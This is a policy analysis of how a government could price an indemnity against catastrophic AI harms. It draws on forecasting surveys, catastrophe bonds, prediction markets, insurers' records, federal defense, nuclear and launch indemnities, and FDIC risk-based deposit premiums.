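Panels do supply probabilities. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the best-known figures, which come from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit. The participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions about world events. They estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median was 2.13 percent among superforecasters and 12 percent among experts.

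They had months to discuss their reasons and earned rewards for persuading others, but the two groups barely converged. The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) reported that the skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 percent, the concerned group put it at 20 percent, and again neither side changed its estimate much.

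The table converts these estimates into premiums for an indemnity capped at $1 trillion. It spreads each probability evenly over the rest of the century and assumes that any such disaster would use up the full amount.

| Group | Event by 2100 | Probability | Annual chance | Annual premium, whole industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 0.0016% | $16 million |
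| Superforecasters (Karger and colleagues) | A tenth of humanity killed | 2.13% | 0.028% | $280 million |
| Experts (Karger and colleagues) | A tenth of humanity killed | 12% | 0.16% | $1.6 billion |
| Concerned group (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Existential catastrophe | 20% | 0.29% | $2.9 billion |

The highest premium is about 180 times the lowest. Split equally among five developers, the charge would range from about $3 million each, a negligible amount for any of them, to $580 million each, which could pay for a lot of safety work. Whoever chose the panel would largely determine the price, so developers and their critics would both try to influence who was on it.

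All four figures also leave out smaller disasters. A power grid failure that cost $1 trillion would use up the indemnity too, and it is probably more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. A government would need forecasts of losses above $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion, which the best-known surveys haven't covered.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answer. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was 5 percent when they asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and 10 percent when they asked about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet a premium based on the second question would be twice as high.

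Forecasters' record on AI is another reason for caution. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts an 8.6 percent chance, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. One miss is weak evidence about anyone's calibration, but both groups also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks, superforecasters by more.

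Forecasters who underestimated the pace of progress didn't necessarily underestimate the danger, because faster progress could also help defenders. The institute also found that people's accuracy on short-term questions didn't correlate with their estimates of long-term risk, so the record doesn't show which group a government should believe. But it does cast doubt on spreading the risk evenly over the century. If dangerous capabilities arrive earlier than forecasters expected, more of the risk falls in the next few years, and the premium today should be higher. A government would also need to commission new estimates, because all of these predate the models of 2025 and 2026.

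One advantage of forecasters over developers is that most wouldn't pay the premium. But they would lose only reputation if they were wrong about an event in 2090.

### The price of a catastrophe bond

Investors in a catastrophe bond do lose money when they are wrong. In the version Reti and Weil proposed for AI in January 2026, a developer sets up a separate company that sells the bond and keeps the investors' money in safe assets, to pay for damage if a defined disaster occurs. The developer pays investors an annual coupon. The more likely they think the disaster is, the higher the coupon they demand, so the coupon reflects their estimate of the risk.

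Investors also want to earn more than they expect to lose. If *E* is the expected annual loss as a share of the bond and *m* is what Reti and Weil call the risk multiple, then:

coupon = *E* + *mE*

They assume an expected loss of 2 percent and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. The 2 percent is their own estimate, so only a real sale would reveal what investors think. Even then, the government would have to guess the multiple to calculate the expected loss from the coupon. A 12 percent coupon implies an expected loss of 4 percent if the multiple is 2, but only 1.7 percent if it is 6. That range is still much narrower than the one the panels produced.

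Even a small bond can be informative. Suppose a $200 million bond pays out in full only if AI causes more than $100 billion of losses across the industry. The bond would cover almost none of the damage, but its coupon would indicate how likely investors think such losses are. The government could combine that probability with loss sizes from an AI data call.

Several things could distort the price. A disaster caused by AI would probably hit AI stocks too, so investors would want extra compensation for a bond that loses money when the rest of their portfolio is falling. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset those losses by betting against technology stocks, but that costs money too. They also argue that if nobody buys the bonds at plausible prices, the risk may be higher than developers or regulators assume. It may be, but investors might instead be avoiding a product they don't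 know how to value.

The definition of the disaster also matters, because if it is poor, the coupon is the price of the wrong event. A bond can pay out automatically when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI gaining access to resources above a set amount. This is quick, but the event may not match the actual damage. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, as an example of such a mismatch.

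Reti and Weil would raise or lower each developer's coupon according to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of that developer's safety practices. This should reward careful developers, but it makes the price a weaker check on expert opinion, because the price would partly reflect the assessors' judgment rather than the market's.

A small market is also easy to manipulate if a much larger bill depends on it. Suppose a developer has issued a $500 million bond, the multiple is 5, and the government sets the premium by multiplying a $1 trillion loss by the probability implied by the bond. If investors put the probability at 0.2 percent, the coupon is 1.2 percent and the premium is $2 billion. The developer could secretly pay investors $3 million a year to accept a coupon of 0.6 percent, which would halve the implied probability and save it $1 billion. To prevent this, the government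 would have to ban side payments and check who owns the bonds, or use the price as only one of several inputs.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market could supply a probability more directly. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event occurs, so a price of 2 cents suggests a chance of about 2 percent.

Like a forecasting reward that arrives after a catastrophe, a contract on human extinction is worthless, so its price should be close to zero whatever traders believe. Less complete disasters cause a milder version of the problem. Let *p* be the probability of the event and let *s* be the value of a dollar owed after the event compared with a dollar in normal times, allowing for the chance that the exchange never pays. The most that a trader should offer for the contract is:

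price = *ps* / (1 − *p* + *ps*)

If *p* is 1 percent and *s* is 0.1, the price is about 0.1 cents, a tenth of what it should be. The price can also be too high. If a disaster would leave traders poorer but banks open, an extra dollar might be worth twice as much as usual to traders afterward, and the price would be nearly 2 cents.

Interest rates can distort the prices of unlikely events, even harmless ones. Suppose a one-year contract costs 3 cents but the true chance is 0.1 percent. A trader who bets against the event has to put up 97 cents to make 3 cents, a return of 3.1 percent. If a savings account pays 4 percent, the trader won't correct the price. An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on deposits. Otherwise, prices of 1 cent and 3 cents may reflect the same probability. For a $1 trillion loss, that two-cent difference changes the annual premium by $20 billion.

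### How well private insurers have priced catastrophes

Among market participants, insurers have the most practice at setting premiums. Trout reviews their record on terrorism, pandemics, nuclear accidents and cyberattacks. The main measure is the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Trout gives 40 to 60 percent as the usual target. A ratio above 90 percent suggests insurers charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40 percent suggests they charged too much.

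Insurers' clearest pricing failure was terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, US insurers usually included it in commercial policies at no extra charge, even after earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it, and at O'Hare airport in Chicago the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. They corrected their mistake quickly, but many customers lost their cover.

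Life insurers had included pandemics in their models and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses against interruption had not expected long lockdowns, and some that thought their policies excluded pandemics lost in court. Trout concludes that insurers price a catastrophe competently when they know it is possible, even if they are unsure how likely it is, and fail when they haven't thought of it. This supports the case for writing AI scenarios, so that insurers can price disasters they might otherwise not consider.

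Nuclear power is the most encouraging case for AI because insurers priced the risk with very few accidents to learn from. A 1981 study found that their premiums implied about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the government at the time estimated one per 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers had been closer. Premiums also have to cover profit and the cost of capital, so the insurers' real estimate was probably lower than 1 in 400. But even if they charged five times the expected loss, their estimate would have been 1 in 2,000, ten times the government's.

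The comparison with nuclear insurance has limits. Nuclear insurers cap what they pay, so their premiums reflect little of the risk of the worst accidents. Estimating how often reactors fail is also easier than estimating how often something as varied as a frontier model could cause a catastrophe.

Cyber insurance is the most disputed case. Trout thinks insurers have priced large attacks fairly well. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused $3 billion of insured losses, but the loss ratio for cyber insurance that year was only 32.4 percent. Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to criminals exploiting the sudden move to remote work during the pandemic. Loss ratios and premiums have since returned to roughly their earlier levels.

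This evidence is weaker than it looks. By Trout's own standard, a ratio of 32.4 percent is a sign of overcharging, so it shows that cyber insurance was profitable, not that it was accurately priced. NotPetya was also a poor test of cyber policies, because Merck's claim, nearly half of the insured loss, was on its property insurance. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes helped keep cyber insurance profitable. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, told Treasury in May that the market still had gaps in cover and volatile prices.

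Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff read the same history more pessimistically in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). By Trout's account, they argue that insurers would find it very hard to price the risk of an individual AI company. They expect premiums to depend mainly on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and the industry that uses its products. Such premiums can cover an insurer's total claims even if they barely differ between careful and careless customers.

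Trout largely accepts this, agreeing that good loss ratios are weak evidence that each customer pays the right price. Trout replies that crude premiums would still discourage companies from deploying risky products too widely, and that insurers can refuse to cover customers who don't take specific precautions. Cyber insurers, for example, often require a second proof of identity at login. This is a reasonable defense of private insurance, but a government that copied those crude premiums would reward care no better than a fee on compute would.

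American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US reactors, shows that insurers can tailor premiums more closely to individual customers. Its engineers inspect each site and can add a surcharge to the premium, and their ratings correlate with the federal regulator's findings. But the engineers can return to the same reactor for decades, while an inspector of a frontier developer would often have a new model to assess within months.

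## What do existing federal indemnities cover and charge?

The US government already promises to pay for disasters that private insurers won't fully cover in defense contracting, nuclear energy and commercial space launch. None of these promises carries a premium that falls when a company takes more care, and most are free. The launch rules come closest to what an AI program would need, because a regulator estimates the risk of each launch and sets the amount of insurance the company must buy accordingly.

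### Defense contractors

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorize agencies to make or change contracts without following the usual contracting laws when this would help national defense. Agencies use it to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous or nuclear risks, such as the explosion of a large rocket motor. NASA and the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Commerce and Treasury can grant this indemnity.

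The law doesn't define "unusually hazardous risk," so each contract must define it. *Special procedures for unusually hazardous or nuclear risks*, a section of the government's purchasing rules (the Federal Acquisition Regulation), requires the contractor to describe the risk and list its insurance, including limits, deductibles and exclusions. Officials must then state that the indemnity would help national defense, that the contractor could face liability beyond the financial protection reasonably available, and that the contractor is complying with government safety requirements. Only the head of the department or agency can approve the request.

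The standard contract clause is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984). It covers third-party claims for death, injury and property damage, and damage to the contractor's and the government's own property, but not lost profits. The contractor's insurance pays first, and the contractor bears the deductible. If the contractor later reduces its insurance, the government doesn't make up the difference.

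The contractor pays no fee, and the indemnity has no dollar limit. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Extraordinary Contractual Actions and the SAFETY Act* (2025), an agency must notify Congress and wait 60 days before using the law to take on most other obligations above $150 million. Indemnities are exempt from that rule, and they can exceed the money Congress has appropriated.

The clause is lenient about willful misconduct. It limits cover only when the misconduct or bad faith is by the contractor's "principal officials", meaning the people who run the whole business, a plant or a major operation. A Department of Defense (2022) report to Congress described the condition more broadly, as the absence of willful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor. When principal officials are at fault, the contractor loses cover only for the government's claims and for its own property. The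 government would still pay the victims' claims, which protects the victims but also a company whose executives knowingly took the risk.

The purchasing rules used to say that agencies could not use the law in a way that "encourages carelessness and laxity". The rewritten rules that agencies received in 2025 appear to drop that sentence.

Between October 2018 and April 2022, contractors made 76 requests for indemnification, and the department approved 59 of the 63 it had finished processing. Most approvals were for conventional programs, such as space launches and missiles with large rocket engines. The report gives no figure for claims paid.

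The refusals show that agencies do some useful screening. The Navy turned down requests covering Tomahawk and hypersonic missiles because it saw no nuclear or unusually hazardous risk, and it believed contractors could insure the Tomahawk privately. Neither the Navy nor DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, approved any requests for hypersonic programs, because other contractors had found commercial insurance for the same or similar work. The Defense Department's contract management agency also employs actuaries who advise on whether a contractor should buy more insurance before receiving indemnity, and safety managers who inspect contractors' sites. These reviews could lead a contractor to become safer in order to qualify, but once it has the indemnity, extra care earns it no discount.

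A related statute for research and development contracts lets the head of a military department authorize indemnity for injuries, property damage and the contractor's own losses that result from an unusually hazardous risk defined in the contract (*Indemnification under research and development contracts*). The loss must also arise from the direct performance of the contract. That condition would exclude most of an AI developer's risk, because a model built partly for the military could also cause a disaster through its commercial customers.

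### AI companies and defense indemnities

No AI company is publicly known to have sought or received either kind of indemnity in 2025 or 2026. The best evidence comes from more than 400 pages of Pentagon documents that a news organization obtained through a lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build AI prototypes for the military. The article mentions no indemnity. But the government heavily redacted many of the documents and had not yet released some of the contracts for classified networks, so an undisclosed indemnity could exist.

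An AI company could probably make a case for a Pentagon indemnity. In a 2021 law asking the Pentagon to review its indemnities, Congress counted classified programs as unusually hazardous if the contractor can't get insurance without revealing secrets to the insurer. OpenAI's models now run on classified networks, where this problem might well arise. The Pentagon found no requests on this ground, but its review ended before the current AI contracts began.

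The administration's public position is much less welcoming. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI companies "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). A week later he said that the government could not absolve developers of responsibility (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026). Bessent was rejecting an exemption from liability. An indemnity with a full-price premium would still make developers pay for the risk, but a free one like the Pentagon's would relieve them of that cost, much as an exemption would.

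### Commercial reactors

According to *Senate Report 109-99*, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because it wanted to guarantee money for victims of a nuclear accident and feared that the risk of extraordinary liability would make insurance too expensive and hold back nuclear power.

Under the original act, the operator of a large reactor had to buy all the private liability insurance available, which was then $60 million. The government indemnified the next $500 million, and the operator's liability was capped at the $560 million total. In return, the operator paid $30 a year per megawatt of heat the reactor could produce. Trout criticizes this fee for ignoring how safely a plant operated.

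For a large reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, the fee was $90,000 a year. That would have matched the government's expected loss if the reactor had about a 1 in 5,600 chance each year of using up the whole $500 million. The fee would have been the same for a badly run reactor with five times that risk.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's layer with the industry's money. Each operator promised to pay up to $5 million per reactor after an accident at any plant in the country. By 1982 there were 80 reactors, so the operators' promises totaled $400 million. Private insurance had grown to $160 million, which brought the two sources together to the old total of $560 million. The government's indemnity for large reactors then ended, although it continued for some small ones, such as those at universities.

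The current arrangement has the same two layers. Private insurance pays the first $500 million for each site. If damages exceed that, every operator pays up to $165.9 million per reactor, including a 5 percent surcharge. The two layers total about $16.3 billion per incident, which is the limit of the industry's liability (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025). Congress has promised to consider further compensation for a larger accident but has not committed to pay it.

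Operators contribute nothing until an accident happens, and then they pay the same amount for each plant, however well it is run. Only the first layer's price depends on care, because insurers can add a surcharge after inspecting a site. The act doesn't cover damage to the plant itself, workers' compensation claims by people employed there, or losses from acts of war. Private insurers have paid all the claims from commercial reactors so far, more than $200 million including legal costs by the World Nuclear Association's count, and the government has paid nothing under its reactor indemnity.

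Several of the AI proposals copy these layers, but the industry layer works because so many companies share it. With 95 reactors, a charge of $165.9 million per reactor raises almost $15.8 billion. Five frontier developers at the same charge would raise about $830 million. To raise $15.8 billion, they would have to promise about $3.2 billion each, which the richest could afford. A $1 trillion fund would require $200 billion each, more than Anthropic's cash. So an industry layer could not replace the government's layer, as it did for nuclear power, for the losses that a priced AI indemnity is meant to cover.

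### Energy Department contractors

The Price-Anderson Act also covers companies that run the Department of Energy's laboratories and nuclear weapons plants. According to *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021), the act requires the department to indemnify these contractors against public liability for a nuclear incident. The department charges them nothing and generally doesn't make them buy private insurance first, since it would pay for that insurance through the contract price. Congress capped the indemnity at $10 billion per incident in 2005, with later adjustments for inflation.

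Like the Pentagon's indemnity, this one covers the public's claims even if the contractor was grossly negligent or acted willfully. It excludes workers' compensation claims, acts of war and damage to the government's property at the site.

Congress recognized that a contractor with such complete protection would have little to fear from lawsuits. In 1988, when it made the indemnity mandatory, it also let the department fine contractors up to $100,000 a day for each violation of nuclear safety rules. The limit has since risen with inflation. People who knowingly and willfully break the rules can face criminal charges. Some nonprofit contractors were exempt from fines until 2005. Their fines in any year now can't exceed the fee they earn from the contract.

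The fines are the closest thing in these arrangements to a charge for carelessness. A contractor can avoid them by following the rules, and the department can impose them before an accident happens. But they apply only when inspectors find that a rule was broken, whereas a risk-priced premium could also reward precautions that no rule requires.

Unlike the reactor indemnity, this one has cost taxpayers a substantial amount. In 2016 Dow Chemical and Rockwell, former operators of the Rocky Flats weapons plant near Denver, agreed to pay $375 million to neighbors who had sued in 1990 over plutonium contamination. The companies' contracts required the department to cover the settlement. The Department of Energy (2023) still called its indemnity cost-effective and said there was no adequate alternative. That may be right, but the department needs companies to do this work, so it has its own reasons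 to keep an arrangement they like.

### Space launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and reentries. Since 1988, federal law has required the operator to insure against harm to third parties and has made the government conditionally responsible for claims above that insurance, up to a limit. The operator, its customers and their contractors also agree not to sue one another and to bear their own losses.

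The amount of insurance depends on the maximum probable loss, which the FAA calculates for each license. The operator supplies details of the vehicle, its flight path and the ways it could fail. The FAA uses these to estimate where debris or toxic material could land, how many people it could hurt and what property it could damage. It then looks for the largest loss that still has at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. If *X* is the loss from a launch:

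maximum probable loss = the largest *ℓ* for which P(*X* ≥ *ℓ*) ≥ 1/10,000,000

Suppose a launch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing at least $20 million of harm, a 1 in 10 million chance of at least $150 million, and a 1 in 50 million chance of at least $2 billion. The operator must buy $150 million of insurance. A flight path farther from a town might reduce that requirement to $50 million, saving the operator the cost of the other $100 million of cover.

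The FAA makes a separate calculation for government property and for government personnel involved in the launch, using a threshold of 1 in 100,000. The law caps the required insurance at $500 million for outsiders' claims and $100 million for government property, or at the amount available on the world market at a reasonable price, if that is less.

The federal layer covers up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today, and the operator is responsible for any claims above that. It costs the operator nothing and excludes the operator's willful misconduct. It is a weaker promise than the others because the government can pay only if Congress provides the money. Congress has always given the program an expiration date. A 2015 law extended it to license applications received by September 30, 2025, and cover for later applications depends on further extensions.

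Free indemnity is easier to defend for launches than in the other cases. If the FAA's calculation is right and the $500 million limit doesn't apply, the chance that a launch leads to claims that reach the federal layer is less than 1 in 10 million. Even if every such accident cost the government the full $4 billion, its expected loss would be under $400 per launch, so a risk-priced premium would hardly be worth collecting.

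That conclusion depends on the FAA's model. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office found that the FAA still valued each casualty at $3 million, a figure it had used since 1988. A value this low makes the required insurance too small and exposes the government to claims from more accidents. The FAA later revised its method.

### The three precedents compared

| | Defense contractors | Large commercial reactors | Energy Department contractors | Space launches |
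| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Loss from a hazard defined in the contract | Nuclear incident | Nuclear incident during contract work | Outsiders' claims above the required insurance |
| Private cover first | Decided case by case | $500 million, then about $15.8 billion from all operators | Usually none | Maximum probable loss, up to $500 million |
| Ceiling on the federal promise | None | No federal layer since 1982 | $10 billion in 2005, since adjusted for inflation | About $4 billion, if Congress provides it |
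| Effect of willful misconduct | Some cover lost if senior officials are responsible | Victims still paid | Victims still paid | Federal cover lost |
| Federal price | None | Formerly a fee based on power | None | None |
| Federal claims paid | Not reported | None | Hundreds of millions of dollars | None known |

The maximum probable loss is the most useful of these ideas for AI because it ties a company's costs to the risk of a particular activity. An AI regulator could require more private insurance for a model with dangerous biological abilities and less for one with strong safeguards. But the loss would be harder to estimate for AI than for a rocket launch, because regulators can simulate how a rocket breaks up and where the pieces fall, while nobody can yet simulate the ways a frontier model might cause a catastrophe.

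The FAA's probability threshold would also work poorly for AI. Even the skeptics in the forecasting study on AI risk gave estimates that imply about a 1 in 62,000 annual chance of an existential catastrophe, roughly 160 times the FAA's threshold for a launch. If a regulator applied that threshold to a year of AI development, the maximum probable loss would be as large as the worst disaster on the regulator's list. Every developer would then reach the $500 million limit on required insurance, so a developer would save nothing by being safer.

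Varying the required insurance also can't replace a premium on the federal layer. In the running example, a developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. If the government covered losses above $500 million, its expected loss would be just under $1 billion a year, compared with less than $400 per launch. None of the three precedents shows how to charge for a risk of that size.

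### What an absence of claims can prove

Supporters of these programs often point out how little the government has paid. Low payouts are some evidence that disasters are not common, but much weaker evidence that they are rare enough to justify charging little or nothing for an indemnity.

The FAA has licensed about 1,000 launches and reentries, and none is known to have produced a claim on the federal layer. If each had a 0.3 percent chance of producing one, the chance of seeing no claims in 1,000 attempts would be about 5 percent, so a risk much above 0.3 percent is unlikely. But 0.3 percent is 30,000 times the FAA's threshold of 1 in 10 million, so confidence that the risk is that low has to come from the engineering model.

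The original reactor fee raises the same problem. Suppose the true annual chance of a $500 million loss had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor. The $90,000 fee would have covered less than a fifth of the expected annual loss, yet after 500 years of reactor operation there would have been a 61 percent chance that the government had paid nothing.

Some losses also take a long time to reach the government. The Rocky Flats suit began in 1990, decades after the contamination it concerned had started, and ended in 2016. For most of this time, counting only payments would have made the indemnity look much cheaper than it was.

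A low number of accidents also doesn't show whether the indemnity made companies careful, because the government has other ways to control them. Reactor operators and launch companies need a federal license, and their regulators can stop them from operating. The Energy Department can fine its contractors or replace them. No US agency licenses frontier models, so an AI indemnity that copied only the financial terms of these programs would leave out controls that may have prevented many claims.

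## How has the FDIC priced risk?

Deposit insurance is the US government's longest-running attempt to charge companies according to their risk. Since 1934, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has protected bank depositors with a fund that the banks pay for. It currently covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Since 1993, riskier banks have paid higher premiums. The FDIC has been fairly good at ranking banks by risk, but it has charged the riskiest ones far less than they cost the fund. Its regular premiums also didn't pay for the rescue of uninsured depositors in 2023.

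### A deposit guarantee as a put option

Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed that a deposit guarantee is a put option on the bank's assets. A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, which is valuable if the thing might lose value. If the assets turn out to be worth more than the bank owes its depositors, the owners pay the depositors and keep the rest. If the assets are worth less, the owners give them up and the FDIC covers the shortfall, so the owners have in effect sold the assets to the FDIC for the amount of the deposits.

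The guarantee's value then follows from the standard Black-Scholes formula for option prices:

*G* = *D* · N(−*d*₁ + *σ*√*T*) − *V* · N(−*d*₁), where *d*₁ = [ln(*V*/*D*) + *σ*²*T*/2] / (*σ*√*T*)

Here *V* is the current value of the bank's assets, *D* is the current value of its deposits, *T* is the number of years until the FDIC next examines the bank, and N is the cumulative normal distribution. The volatility *σ* measures how much the value of the assets tends to move in a year.

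Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets, owes depositors $95 million, and faces an examination in a year. If its assets have a volatility of 3 percent, the FDIC's guarantee of the deposits is worth about $52,000. If the bank switches to assets with 6 percent volatility, the guarantee is worth about $640,000, and the owners gain the difference at the FDIC's expense. At the FDIC's original flat rate, about 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits, the bank would pay $79,000 either way. Owing depositors less reduces the value of the guarantee. With the riskier assets but only $90 million of deposits, it is worth about $91,000.

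A flat premium therefore rewards both risky assets and heavy borrowing, which is the judgment-proof problem in another form.

Economists still use Merton's approach. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* applies it to stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value. The formula requires the value and volatility of a firm's assets, which economists can estimate for a listed bank from its share price. A government couldn't price an AI indemnity this way because no market price measures how much harm an AI model might do to outsiders.

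### From flat rates to no rates

The FDIC charged every bank the same premium rate for nearly sixty years. After bank failures in the 1980s drained the insurance fund, Congress ordered the agency in 1991 to base premiums on risk. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020), written by agency staff, describes what followed.

The first system, which began in 1993, sorted banks into nine groups using two measures. One was capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The other was the rating examiners give each bank, from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest). The rating, now called CAMELS, covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and, since 1996, sensitivity to market risk.

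The table gives three of the nine groups. Premiums are in basis points, or cents per $100 of domestic deposits. The failure rates include years before 1993, for which the FDIC worked out which group each bank would have been in.

| Group | Share failing within five years (1985–2000 data) | Premium at the start, 1993 | Premium from late 1996 to 2006 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalized, rated 1 or 2 | 0.77% | 23 | 0 |
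| Adequately capitalized, rated 3 | 5.51% | 29 | 10 |
| Less than adequately capitalized, rated 4 or 5 | 28.84% | 31 | 27 |

Banks in the worst group failed about 37 times as often as those in the best group, but at first they paid only 35 percent more. The FDIC kept the range of premiums narrow partly because it had to rebuild its insurance fund, and most of the money had to come from the many healthy banks. It also feared that charging weak banks premiums that matched their risk would push them into failure.

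That second reason applies much less to AI. The FDIC insures against bank failure, so a premium high enough to bankrupt a bank would cause the loss it was supposed to cover. If a premium bankrupted a dangerous AI developer, the developer would stop training models. The government might still worry about who bought the models, but the bankruptcy wouldn't trigger the indemnity.

By 1996 the fund had reached its legal target of 1.25 percent of insured deposits. Congress then prohibited the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks while the fund stayed at or above the target. About 95 percent of banks paid nothing for roughly a decade. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks holding $262 billion of deposits had never paid a premium.

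Tying premiums to the target conflated two purposes of a premium, funding the insurer and charging each bank for its risk. When the fund is full, the insurer has enough money for now, but a bank that takes more risk still adds to expected losses. This mistake would be especially likely in an AI program, because its fund could grow for decades without a claim.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act of 2005, which Congress passed in February 2006, let the FDIC charge every bank premiums regardless of the size of the deposit insurance fund. From 2007 the agency used four risk categories, with premiums from 5 to 43 basis points. It also began charging new banks in the safest category that category's highest rate, because new banks fail more often.

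### The scorecards

The financial crisis led to another redesign. Until 2011 banks paid premiums on their domestic deposits, so a bank could reduce its bill by borrowing in other ways. Congress changed the base for premiums to total assets minus tangible equity, which is close to everything the bank owes. This raised the share of premiums paid by banks with more than $10 billion in assets from 70 percent to about 80 percent, in line with their 80 percent share of the industry's assets.

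The FDIC also introduced scorecards for these larger banks. A performance score combines the examiners' ratings with measures of how well the bank could withstand stress, such as its holdings of risky assets, the concentration and growth of its loans, and its ability to raise cash. A loss severity score estimates how much the fund would lose if the bank failed. The FDIC combines the two into a total score, which it converts into a premium. The most complex banks have a separate scorecard.

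The FDIC can adjust a bank's score if it leaves out something important. In 2020 one large bank argued that the scorecard overstated the losses on its government-backed mortgages. FDIC staff agreed to lower the bank's score by 5 points but refused to change how they classified another part of its portfolio. An AI program would probably need a similar process, since a standard formula is bound to score some safeguards incorrectly.

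The FDIC bases small banks' premiums on examiners' ratings and seven financial ratios rather than on a scorecard. It chose the ratios because they help predict failure within three years.

Chris Summers of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City gives the current range for established small banks as 5 to 32 basis points a year before adjustments. A bank with a $5 billion assessment base would pay between $2.5 million and $16 million a year. This range is wide enough to matter to a bank's managers, although all but the weakest banks pay rates toward the lower end.

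In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting these rates by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 basis point for large ones, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026). The proposal would also raise the threshold for being treated as a large bank from $10 billion to $30 billion in assets. The fund had risen to 1.43 percent of insured deposits, above its current minimum of 1.35 percent. A healthy fund also led to lower rates in 1996, when some banks paid nothing, but under this proposal every bank would still pay a premium.

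Large banks could earn a further discount of up to 1 basis point. They would get half for passing a test of whether they can assemble within 48 hours the records a buyer would need, and half for giving the FDIC temporary access to their data systems. These steps could reduce the cost of a bank's failure, though they don't make failure less likely.

### Were the premiums fair, and did banks respond?

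Using data from 2007 to 2012, a period that includes the financial crisis, Garnett and colleagues report that 0.51 percent of banks in the safest quarter of the top category failed within five years, compared with 60.6 percent in the bottom category. The annual chances of failure were therefore about 0.1 percent and 17 percent. Assuming for simplicity that each failure cost the fund 10 cents per dollar of deposits, fair premiums would have been about 1 basis point for the safest banks and 170 for the riskiest. Under its 2007 schedule, the FDIC charged them 5 and 43.

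Nobody setting premiums in 2006 could have known how many banks would fail, so part of this gap was visible only in hindsight. But when the FDIC chose its premiums for the weaker categories, it knew they were well below the historical cost of failures in those categories.

Earlier researchers used Merton's model to test the flat rate, with varying results. Alan Marcus and Israel Shaked estimated in 1984 that most of the large banks they studied were paying more than the guarantee was worth. George Pennacchi showed in 1987 that the result depends on how much control regulators have. The guarantee is fairly cheap if regulators can make a weak bank rebuild its capital, but it is worth much more if the bank can keep gambling with insured deposits.

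The FDIC has become better at telling risky banks from safe ones. When it redesigned small-bank premiums in 2016, it tested how well the old and new methods would have predicted bank failures in the financial crisis. Its measure, the accuracy ratio, is 1 if every bank that failed had a worse score than every bank that survived, and 0 if the scores did no better than chance. For failures in the three years after 2006, the old method's ratio was 0.35 and the new one's was 0.70. For the three years after 2010, both were above 0.93 because weak banks were easy to spot by then.

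This test favors the new method, because the FDIC had fitted its model to many of the same failures. The old method's low score is more informative. It shows that just before the crisis, when higher premiums could have discouraged risky lending, the system could barely distinguish the banks that were about to fail from other banks.

There is less evidence that premiums changed banks' behavior. The best example is a 2013 study by Kreicher, McCauley and McGuire for the Bank for International Settlements. It found that US-chartered banks, especially large ones, relied less on volatile wholesale funding and more on domestic deposits after the 2011 change made other borrowing subject to premiums. US branches of foreign banks, which the change didn't affect, made no such shift. Garnett and colleagues report the direction of the shift but not its size, and they note that many other banking rules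 changed at the same time. Still, the comparison with foreign branches suggests that banks respond when a premium makes a choice more expensive. The study doesn't show whether they also make safer loans to earn a better risk score.

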